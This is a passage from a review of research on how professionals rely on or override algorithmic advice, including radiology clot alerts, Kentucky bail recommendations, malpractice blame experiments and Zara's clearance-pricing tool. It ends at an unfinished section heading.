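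The records also lack the radiologists' first opinions. The typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived in 99.7% of cases, and may well have noticed the clot by then. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11% of scans before the software was introduced and 10.25% afterwards. Either the software changed few diagnoses, or it added about as many as it removed.

The death rates don't show whether the software helped. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, although the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%. The later patients may have been sicker, because 75% of scans came from emergency departments after the software was introduced, up from 56% before.

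### Why rejections fell

Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second, and the rate then roughly stabilized. They may have learned which flags to believe or become more willing to defer to the software.

An invented example shows why the rejection rate can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and radiologists reject 30 of every 100 flags in the first year and 12 in the second. In the first year, they reject all 15 false alarms and 15 real clots, so they make 15 wrong decisions. If they then learn to recognize real clots, their 12 rejections might all be false alarms, and their only wrong decisions would be accepting the other 3. If they just become more deferential, they might reject 6 false alarms and 6 real clots. They would still make 15 wrong decisions, because they would also accept 9 false alarms.

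Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage agreement to reduce missed diagnoses and legal liability. Staff changes could also have contributed, since the study does not follow a fixed group of radiologists.

The learning explanation holds only if radiologists find out whether the flags were right. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people came to follow a reliable assistant more than an unreliable one only if they received feedback on its accuracy. To tell whether radiologists had such feedback, researchers would need hospital records showing what the radiologists later learned about each patient.

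Follow-up scans provide a rough check on who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the software, 1,375 (under 4%) had another within 30 days. Where a radiologist had rejected the software's flag, the radiologist and the software both found a clot in 31% of second scans, and neither found one in 65%. Where only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot, neither found one in 54% of second scans. But the patients who returned were probably unusual cases. A clot can also form between scans or shrink with treatment, so a second scan cannot prove who was right about the first.

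Radiologists also varied widely around the average. Those most inclined to disagree (the 95th percentile) rejected about 65% of flags at the start, 30% by year two and about 50% by year five. The later rise doesn't fit a steady drift towards deference. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, while experience made no clear difference. Without the ground truth, we can't tell from these differences who used the software better.

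### Opposite reasons for the same agreement rate

The study also includes a usage log, a software record of whether and how a person opened, viewed or accepted a tool's output. This log recorded whether radiologists moved the cursor over an alert before signing the report. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with flags |
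|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The groups that hovered least and most had the same agreement rate, possibly for opposite reasons. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group bypassed the alerts and relied on its own reading of the scan. The group that hovered most may have examined the evidence closely and found reasons to reject some of the flags. If so, a manager who wanted better decisions might encourage the first group to look at the alerts, but that advice wouldn't help the second group.

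If the first group ignored the software, their 81% also shows how much agreement can occur without any influence from it. But a radiologist can notice a bright orange alert without touching it. The log also records hover time as one minute for everyone, so it doesn't distinguish a glance from careful study.

The pattern is somewhat fragile because each group contains fewer than 40 radiologists and the averages weight them all equally, whether they read a handful of scans or a thousand.

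### What usage logs leave out

Logs usually record how people use a tool in more detail than how it affects their decisions. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* examines an AI adviser at 16 Kenyan health centres. For each visit, the log recorded an identifier, the centre, the date, whether the clinician used the adviser, which prompt they chose, how many times they used it, and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down. None of these entries shows whether the clinician changed the treatment. The researchers then did qualitative research with staff at eight of the centres.

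Even a complete chat history may not show whether the person followed the chatbot's advice. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people ask chatbots for personal judgements and decisions, notes that usage data often leave this unclear.

Use can also look common or rare depending on whether it is measured as the share of people who used a tool or the share of work done with it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* follows emergency departments that introduced an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. About half of the 329 clinicians used the scribe during the study, but it produced only about one in twelve of the notes.

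Logs can also miss users. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) describes a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone that logged queries under each teacher's identifier. In a survey, 40% of respondents reported lending their phones to other teachers so they could use the chatbot. The log would attribute the borrowers' queries to the phone's owner.

### What self-reports add, and where they go wrong

Only the survey revealed that teachers shared their phones. Surveys and interviews can also reveal unofficial use of public chatbots and people's reasons for avoiding a source. Pal and colleagues, for example, conclude from their interviews that even if students trusted human experts more, they would not rely on them more while social barriers remained.

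Questionnaires are also a sensible way to measure trust itself. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that behavioural measures are less suitable because trust is a subjective attitude. Questionnaire answers predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so they are informative about a group but a poor guide to any one person.

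Survey answers and behaviour can also differ. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. A survey of these radiologists would have found algorithm aversion that did not appear in their decisions. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a review, reports discrepancies between self-reports and behaviour in several other studies.

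People also misjudge how much time a tool saves. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii through a three-month trial of an AI scribe. The share who reported spending at least eight hours a week on medical records outside clinic hours fell from 32% to 8%. In the software's records, after-hours work fell only from 27.5 to 23.9 minutes a day, a change that was not statistically significant.

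The comparison is imperfect because the survey included everyone, whereas the logged figures cover only the 45 heaviest users. But one would expect heavy users to save the most time, so including the rest would probably not close the gap. The clinicians also reported much less mental effort, which the log could not have measured and which may be a real benefit even if they saved little time.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar gap with simple tasks such as adding two numbers. People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about 8. The paper also cites a trial in which AI slowed professional software developers down, contrary to expectations. In the study itself, one group predicted that they would use AI for 33% of tasks, while another group, free to choose, used it for 47%. Because different people made the predictions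 and did the tasks, the study shows how far off the average prediction was, but not how wrong any individual was.

Self-reports of chatbot use can be too low or too high. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues underreported how often they asked chatbots for personal judgements, whereas the teachers in Sierra Leone reported more chatbot use than the logs showed. Some of the teachers' extra use may have been real, since they could have used a colleague's phone.

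### How much of the disagreement is a difference of measure?

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses | Where researchers mainly use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice (share of the distance to the advice that a person moves) | First and final numerical estimates | Whether moving was right | Judge-advisor experiments |
| Agreement and override rates | The tool's output and the final decision | What the person would have decided alone | Workplace records, some experiments |
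| Switch fraction | First and final decisions | Whether switching was right, and smaller shifts in opinion | Experiments |
| Appropriate reliance | Ground truth and, in newer versions, a first decision | The person's reasons | Experiments |
| Usage log | Software that records activity | Influence on decisions, and use outside the system | Field studies |
| Survey | Honest answers and good memories | Behaviour that people misjudge | Vignette experiments, staff surveys |
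| Observation and interviews | Long access to a workplace | Precise rates, and influence that nobody notices | Workplace ethnographies |

Differences between these measures could entirely explain some apparent contradictions between laboratory and workplace findings. Suppose a loan officer refuses applicants whose risk of default seems to be above 20%. The officer puts one applicant's risk at 10%, then sees a tool's estimate of 25% and its recommendation to refuse. The officer moves 45% of the way towards the tool's figure, to about 17%, and approves the loan. An experimenter would record a weight of advice of 0.45, the same as the average for the algorithm's advice in Logg and her colleagues' photograph task. The bank would record an override, and an ethnographer might see an officer look at the tool and carry on as before.

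Reports that people "use" or "ignore" algorithms therefore conflict much less than they seem to. None of the studies described so far took all these measures from the same people in both settings, so we can't say what percentage of the disagreement would disappear if every study used the same measure.

Some of the disagreement would remain even if every study used the same measure. Lebovitz and her colleagues watched for changes of opinion after radiologists saw the tool's output, which is close to what a switch fraction measures. They used the same method in every department, so a difference of measure can't explain why the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds and the breast radiologists rarely did.

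## How does being answerable for a decision change the use of an algorithm?

A radiologist who misses a cancer may have to explain the mistake to the patient, the hospital and a court, while someone who misjudges the size of a crowd in an online experiment never has to explain it to anyone. Accountability is the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish the decision-maker. Most experiments on algorithmic advice leave it out, so it may explain part of the difference between their results and what ethnographers see. It is less obvious whether accountability should make people follow software more or less.

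Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, distinguish accountability for the outcome of a decision from accountability for the process that led to it. A fund that pays its managers according to their returns holds them accountable for the outcome, while a hospital that checks whether nurses completed a safety checklist, whatever happened to the patient, is judging the process.

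People who are accountable only for outcomes can't excuse a bad result by saying "the software told me to", so they should follow a tool only when it is more likely than they are to be right. If they are accountable for their process instead, having followed an approved tool may be a good defence even when the result is bad. Neither kind of accountability always leads to better judgement. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability led to better judgements in simple tasks, but not in more complex ones.

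### Cover and control

People who have to answer for their decisions might follow a tool more often because it protects them from blame. A loan officer can point to the borrower's high score after a default. But they might also override the tool more often, because if they will be blamed anyway, they may prefer to rely on their own judgement. Some of the senior IT workers in Allen and Choudhury's study seem to have reasoned this way.

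Both responses can be rational. Suppose an employee disagrees with a tool and thinks their own answer has a 60% chance of being right and the tool's answer has a 40% chance. The table gives invented blame scores, from 0 to 10, for two organizations.

| | Organization A | Organization B |
|---|---|---|
| Follow, and the tool is right | 0 | 0 |
| Follow, and the tool is wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Override, and the employee is right | 0 | 0 |
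| Override, and the employee is wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Average blame from following | 1.2 | 6 |
| Average blame from overriding | 4 | 4 |

Managers in Organization A forgive mistakes that came from the tool, while managers in Organization B punish every mistake equally. To avoid blame, an employee in A should override the tool only when more than 83% sure of their own answer, compared with 50% in B. An employee whose confidence falls between those thresholds should therefore follow the tool in A and override it in B, despite having the same opinion of it in both.

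The employee in A is following advice that they think is probably wrong, so a researcher who compared override rates might mistakenly conclude that the staff in A trust the tool more.

An employer can also make it harder for employees to override an algorithm, even when they are right. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, mention a child-welfare hotline where staff needed a supervisor's approval to override.

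### Valuing a house for a lender

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tested accountability in a judge-advisor experiment. They asked 410 people online to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value, either to decide whether to sell it (an operating decision) or to state its value on a business loan application (a reporting decision). They expected the reporting group to feel more accountable because a loan officer would review the figure. The advice came from either an algorithm or an estate agent and was always 6% below the participant's first estimate.

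Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 when applying for the loan. The difference supports the idea of cover, although the researchers had not specifically predicted it.

Other participants also learned that 90% of the advisor's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price. This raised the algorithm's weight to 0.65 in the selling task but made no real difference in the loan task, where the weight was 0.70. The same information about the estate agent raised the agent's weight in the loan task from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and her colleagues think that accountable people examine an accuracy rate more closely, notice that it implies some errors, and forgive an algorithm's errors less readily than a person's. The evidence for this is weak, because the accuracy rate's effect on the algorithm's weight did not differ reliably between the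 two tasks (p = 0.06 on a one-sided test, or about 0.12 on the usual two-sided one).

A second experiment suggests why an algorithm might protect people from blame. The researchers asked 101 people to choose an advisor for the loan application. Of those whose goal was an "objective" estimate, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% of those whose goal was an "accurate" one. The difference could be due to chance, but people who expect questions would plausibly want a source that looks unbiased.

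### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real bail decisions by judges in Kentucky. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer describes the case to a judge by phone. The judge then takes a few minutes to decide on bail, including whether the defendant must post money to be released. In early 2011, the officer could also tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. That June, a new law added a recommendation not to require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

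Judges already had access to the risk level, so the recommendation should have changed very little if algorithms affect judges only by informing them. But judges also have to consider blame. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but if the judge keeps that person in jail, nobody can find out whether it was necessary. A recommendation to release the defendant makes the visible mistake less damaging for the judge because, as Albright told McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

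The data cover about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges required no money in 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk cases. After the law, this share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, which received no recommendation.

Some of the increase could have come from new information, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other roughly 20%, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Albright also looked at people who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges would have learned almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet the share of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from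 66%.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence that judges followed it to avoid blame. The court records do not measure how much blame judges expected. Judges may have followed the recommendation because they believed the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. They also had to give a reason for an override, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

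The judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. Someone who looked only at that override rate might have missed the recommendation's large effect. Although bail became more lenient, a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

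Judges risk less blame for leniency when an algorithm recommends it, but they can still choose which defendants benefit. Lee and colleagues describe another study by Albright, in which judges overrode Kentucky's lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Accountability can make judges harsher when an algorithm recommends detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards.

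### How jurors assign fault

Whether following a tool protects a professional depends on how others judge the decision. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a vignette experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist was being sued for missing bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

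| What the jurors learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the case did not mention AI) | 56% |
| It also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| It also missed the bleeding, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

A radiologist who missed the bleeding was much harder to defend when the AI had found it. Telling jurors about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

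The same research group then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged the bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. If real jurors think the same way, the radiologists whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed may also have had some legal protection when they dismissed an AI mark, because they had read the scan first without the AI.

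A radiologist can't learn from these experiments how much blame to expect for a false alarm. Someone who wrongly accepts an AI's report of bleeding might deny a stroke patient a useful drug. A radiologist deciding whether to override the AI would need to weigh that risk against the risk of missing a real bleed.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared errors made with and against an AI's advice. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. The final sample of 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians rated how reasonable the decision was on a seven-point scale.

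The Americans gave the standard dose an average rating of 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German adults, it raised the rating by 0.3 points for the standard dose and less than 0.1 for the nonstandard one, so how much the AI's support protects a doctor may vary between countries.

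Physicians' opinions matter more than the public's in real German cases, because courts there rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The German physicians were more lenient than the public, but they also rated doctors who rejected standard advice as less reasonable (5.31) than doctors who accepted it (6.03).

All of these participants judged a short description on their own, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. Tacconelli and his colleagues point out that there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study instead.

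### The person nearest the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, although here it is the technology and its makers that are protected, at the operator's expense. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice in because of automation.

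The jurors' answers partly fit Elish's argument. When the AI missed the bleeding too, the share blaming the radiologist fell only from 56% to 50%. Some doctors also expect the blame to stay with the doctor. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor imagined a patient's suicide after a psychiatrist had trusted the machine and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Other doctors in the study worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the AI.

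Someone who expects full blame for either kind of mistake, like the employee in Organization B, has good reason to rely on their own judgement. But Elish's cases concern who takes the blame after a failure, and do not test whether people who foresee that blame use automation less.

How much following an algorithm's advice protects someone from blame probably also depends on who endorsed the algorithm. Kentucky's judges could point to a law that the state legislature had passed, while a radiologist can point only to software that the hospital bought, and the hospital may have told its doctors to check the results.

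### A model of shared liability

An employer can change these incentives by deciding who pays for mistakes. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a company that offers medical advice online. Its physicians can quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make their own, which takes more effort but is more accurate. The company decides what share of the loss from a wrong diagnosis the physician must pay. Physicians switch to making their own diagnoses when their share exceeds:

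extra effort / (loss from an error × gain in accuracy)

In Xiao's main example, an error costs 2,000, and physicians are right 95% of the time when they diagnose independently and 90% when they confirm the AI's answer. Independent diagnosis takes extra effort worth 60, so physicians choose it only if their share of an error's cost is above 60 / (2,000 × 0.05), or 60%. If an error costs 4,000, this threshold falls to 30%. The company's cheapest policy in the main example is to make physicians pay 40%, which is low enough that they keep confirming the AI's answers.

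This is a model, not evidence of what physicians do. Xiao chose the numbers partly so that both ways of working would appear in the results. In the model, physicians bear the same share of a loss whether or not they follow the AI, so following it does not protect them. If courts or employers treated physicians more leniently for following the AI, physicians would keep confirming its answers even when their share of the loss was somewhat above the model's threshold.

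### Can a laboratory reproduce accountability?

Experimenters can make people feel slightly more accountable. Aghazadeh and her colleagues asked participants how concerned they were about justifying their use of the advice, and the average was 3.82 out of 7 for the loan application and 3.44 for the selling decision. No loan officer reviewed the estimates, and participants finished in about seven minutes on average. The two tasks also differed in other ways, such as the reason for wanting a high valuation, so the slight increase in accountability may not fully explain the change in reliance.

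Employees also know the preferences of the people they answer to at work. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasize information that was acceptable to those people but not always the most accurate. An employee whose manager has just bought a tool can probably guess what the manager wants to hear about it. The account managers who pretended to use their company's sales algorithm gave the acceptable answer without changing how they worked. A laboratory participant who answers to an unknown experimenter has much less reason to pretend.

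Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that experiments can also miss what a demand for accountability implies about a working relationship. For example, doctors who must write a justification for every override may conclude that the hospital does not trust them, and resent the software as a result. They may also accept its advice just to avoid the paperwork.

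An employer could test some of this directly by requiring randomly selected teams to give written reasons for overriding the algorithm. The test would involve real colleagues, real managers and decisions that matter, but it would leave out the threat of a lawsuit or a lost election, which a researcher cannot ethically assign to anyone.

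## How do workload and established routines change use?

Most employees already had a way of making a decision before their employer bought a tool for it. They may keep using their old method even if nobody would blame them for following the tool, and a heavy workload may make the old method more attractive. The clothing retailer Zara is a well-documented case because its records include both the prices an algorithm recommended and the prices managers chose.

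### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country decides which prices to cut each week, with help from a small committee. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes how managers did this before they had an algorithm. A weekly report showed how much stock remained and when it would run out at the current rate of sales. Managers aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock, and they usually cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale.

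Zara's managers also cut prices to save themselves work. Under Zara's rules, products of the same type and price form a category, and during the sale prices can fall but not rise. If a manager cuts the €19.95 tops to €14.95, they join the tops that already cost €14.95, and all of them must have the same price until the sale ends. The manager then has one fewer price to set every week.

A shop can make more money by leaving some stock unsold. If it has 100 shirts and could sell 70 at €20 or all 100 at €12, the higher price brings in €1,400 and the lower one €1,200. Zara's algorithm forecasts demand and searches for the prices that maximize revenue, even if some stock remains. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

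Zara then introduced the tool gradually in its other countries. Managers had to use it in countries where Zara owned the shops, although they could override its prices. In franchise countries, where another company ran the shops, managers could ignore it. Zara expected managers to follow the recommendations voluntarily because they earned more when they brought in more revenue. But in the sale for the autumn-winter 2010 season, managers set the recommended price in only 61.0% of cases in company-owned countries and 46.4% in franchise countries. They often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving unchanged.

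### Signs of the old rule

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute many of the overrides to status quo bias, a tendency to keep doing things the existing way even when a better way is available. Managers overrode the tool more often when stock seemed likely to be left over, as they would if they were still following the old rule. In company-owned countries, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3% relative increase in the probability of an override, from an average of 39.0% to about 39.9%. The effect therefore matters mainly for products that were selling very slowly.

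Managers also seem to have kept trying to reduce the number of prices. They had more than 200 categories at the start of the sale. In company-owned countries, each extra category within a product group, such as women's basic shirts, was associated with a 6.8% higher probability of an override (from 39.0% to about 41.6%). In franchise countries, each extra category was associated with a 2.8% lower probability, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Franchise managers still followed the old rule when they did override the tool, typically ending up with one category fewer than it had recommended, as managers in company-owned countries did.

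The old rule doesn't obviously explain every override. In countries where the company owns the stores, about two in five overrides set a price above the recommended one, even though higher prices make stock harder to clear. Some of these may have come from merging categories. For example, the tool might have recommended cutting the price of the cheaper of two categories, and the manager might have left it unchanged so that the more expensive category could be marked down to match. Other managers may have known something about local demand that the algorithm did not. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that sales records can't prove which bias, if any, caused the overrides.

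The habits people keep also vary between workplaces. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes a study by Garcia and colleagues of hotel managers, who could leave a room price unchanged with almost no effort. They changed prices too rarely and lost revenue, although they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. At Zara, by contrast, managers often cut prices that the tool would have left unchanged. They were attached to a rule for changing prices rather than to the prices themselves. To predict how staff will depart from a tool's advice, one therefore has to know what they did before as well as that they resist change.

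### Two changes to the display

The designers of Zara's tool had modelled its screen on the old weekly reports, so it still displayed stock and run-out times prominently. Zara changed the screen twice to draw attention to revenue. In 2011 it added a score that gave revenue from the sale as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. In 2012 it added the manager's own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year.

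The first change had no measurable effect on how often franchise managers followed the tool's recommendations. The estimate was a rise of about 1 percentage point, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 5. After the second change, the share of recommendations they followed rose by about 9.5 points from a starting level of 46.4%.

The likely reason is that a score of, say, 40 means little on its own. Managers could compare the run-out date with the last day of the sale and see at once whether they had a problem. They had nothing to compare the score with until Zara added the previous year's figure.

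Another possibility is that managers just needed time to get used to the score, which they had been seeing for a year by then. Zara made each change for everyone at once, so its records can't rule this out. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca instead compared franchise managers with managers in company-owned countries over the same period. This comparison may understate the effect, because the second group also saw the new screen. They had helped improve it, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics* reports that they were already taking the score into account before the screen showed it.

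The second change had the largest effect on the franchise managers who had followed the tool least. The rate at which they followed its recommendations rose by 15.3 points, while the rate among those who had followed it most fell by 4.7 points. Some of the narrowing between the groups would probably have happened anyway, because unusually high or low figures tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that would not explain the rise in the average. Even after both changes, managers followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

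### Two ways a heavy workload can act

Someone with too little time to examine advice can accept it without much thought or fall back on habit. Both save effort, so workload alone doesn't predict whether people will rely on a tool more or less. At Zara, having more prices to set was associated with more overrides in company-owned countries and slightly fewer in franchise countries.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest two reasons for the difference. Franchise managers may have thought the tool was meant for complicated cases. Managers of countries with company-owned stores all set prices at Zara's headquarters in Spain, where they could compare themselves with one another. They may have wanted to prove their skill when the work got harder. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers could not test either.

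Zara's pricing rules also gave busy managers an unusually good reason to keep their old habit of merging categories. Merging two categories reduces the work in every remaining week of the sale, whereas accepting the tool's price saves some thought this week but may leave as many prices to set next week.

### Recommending jokes to a queue

Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, tested the effect of workload in a laboratory experiment. Roughly 400 participants, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, recommended jokes to simulated customers in five rounds of five minutes each. They saw each customer's ratings of four jokes, then picked one of eight others to recommend. Some participants could click a button to see an algorithm's choice, which they could submit or replace.

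Snyder and colleagues made the time pressure visible by showing customers waiting in a queue on the screen. Customers arrived at random times, on average every eight seconds in the busy version. Participants earned more when the customer liked the joke and when the customer received it quickly, including time spent in the queue.

The researchers varied how busy participants were and whether they had a better algorithm, a worse one or none. Participants were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when the algorithm was better and when they were busier. Compared with participants who had no algorithm, those with the better one recommended better jokes, and those with the worse one recommended slightly worse jokes.

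The algorithm didn't always save time. Participants with an algorithm served customers faster than those without one only when they were busy and had the better algorithm, although everyone would have benefited from working faster. That group also increasingly submitted the algorithm's choice by default in later rounds. Someone who considers whether to take the advice may save no time, and the lung radiologists at Urbanside spent extra time checking their tool's marks.

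The team could also increase reliance without adding pressure. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier paper on their work, reports that people relied more on the algorithm after learning about it, especially after reading an abstract description of its benefits.

These participants had no habit to fall back on, since recommending jokes from four ratings was presumably new to them. They also could not merge categories to reduce their later work, as Zara's managers did. Pressing the algorithm's button was the quickest way to avoid thinking through a recommendation. Perhaps a heavy workload pushes people towards whatever takes the least effort, which is the algorithm for a beginner and the old rule for an experienced manager. This would reconcile the experiment with the results from Zara's company-owned countries, but it fits the franchise managers less well, since they also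 knew the old rule.

Professionals do not always return to habit under pressure. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts had limited time for half of the images, and the AI's estimates influenced them more on those. Wrong advice did not overturn correct assessments more often under time pressure, but when it did overturn them, the errors were larger. Returning to their usual method may not have saved the experts much time, because they would still have had to estimate the percentage of tumour cells themselves. Rosbach and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, one in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and one in which it reduced it.

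### More patients or more messages

Workload can mean many cases, little time for each, or many messages in each case. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separated some of these in the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. The clinics' software showed reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine or a diabetes test, usually when a clinician opened the patient's record.

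Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. But clinicians who had more visits in a year were no less likely to accept reminders. Visits per year is a crude measure of time pressure, so this second result does not rule out an effect of time pressure on acceptance. A part-time doctor may have few visits in a year and still have to rush through every one.

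More than a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10% for every increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. A doctor who has already decided against a test has a good reason to dismiss the second reminder, although people often call this alert fatigue. The researchers also followed six new reminders and did not find the steady decline in acceptance that one would expect if clinicians had simply become numb to them.

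Advice can also come at the wrong moment in a routine. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting an alert about something else: "updating the resuscitation right then is not a priority". The participant did not say the alert was wrong, and might have acted on it an hour later. In a judge-advisor experiment, by contrast, the advice always appears when the participant is ready to consider it.

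### Drivers who know the area

Some routines come from knowledge of a particular place. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used records of individual tasks and surveys of drivers to study a large Asian ridesharing platform that had introduced recommendations about where drivers should go.

Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their past experience of that location at that time. For example, a driver who has usually found passengers quickly outside a station at 6 p.m. may stay there even if the app recommends leaving. The same driver might follow the app in an unfamiliar suburb, so a questionnaire about attitudes to algorithms would poorly predict what the driver does in either place.

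Status quo bias is only one possible explanation for the drivers' refusals. The platform designed the algorithm to make the whole system more efficient, and Liu and colleagues note that this goal can conflict with drivers' own incentives. Sending some cars away from a crowded station may shorten waiting times across the city, but the drivers who leave lose a quick fare. Zara's managers had less reason to suspect such a conflict, since their pay and the algorithm's recommendations both depended on revenue.

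Drivers were also less likely to follow the algorithm when other drivers' actions contradicted it, and they tended to imitate one another when uncertain. Imitation may not explain the whole pattern, because nearby drivers often know the same things. If a concert is about to end, each driver may stay for that reason, regardless of what the others do.

More experienced drivers imitated others less and followed the algorithm more, and good results from the algorithm had the same effects. General experience can therefore make a driver more likely to follow the algorithm even when their memory of a particular street corner makes them less likely to.

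### Which parts a laboratory can reproduce

Participants in a typical judge-advisor experiment have no established way of doing the task, only a first estimate they made a few seconds earlier. Zara's managers had a rule they had used in previous sales. Estimates in these experiments also usually don't affect later ones, whereas one week's price cut at Zara could change how many decisions the manager faced for the rest of the season. An experiment with a single decision would therefore leave out a large part of the rule's appeal.

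Experimenters can reproduce the more immediate parts of workload quite well by setting time limits, adding a queue, increasing the number of options or interrupting people with messages. By using several rounds, Snyder and colleagues could even watch people begin to accept the algorithm's choice by default. Months of tiredness, or duties unrelated to the tool that take up the same afternoon, are much harder to reproduce.

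An experimenter could also create a small routine by teaching half the participants Zara's old rule and having them set prices with it for several sessions. Everyone would then get the algorithm, with some people setting a few prices and others setting many. If a heavier workload reduced reliance only among those who had learned the rule, habit would be a good explanation for the overrides in Zara's company-owned countries. If a heavier workload increased reliance in both groups, the overrides would more likely be due to something the experiment had left out, such as the comparison with colleagues at headquarters.

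## What happens when no one can soon tell whether the algorithm was right?

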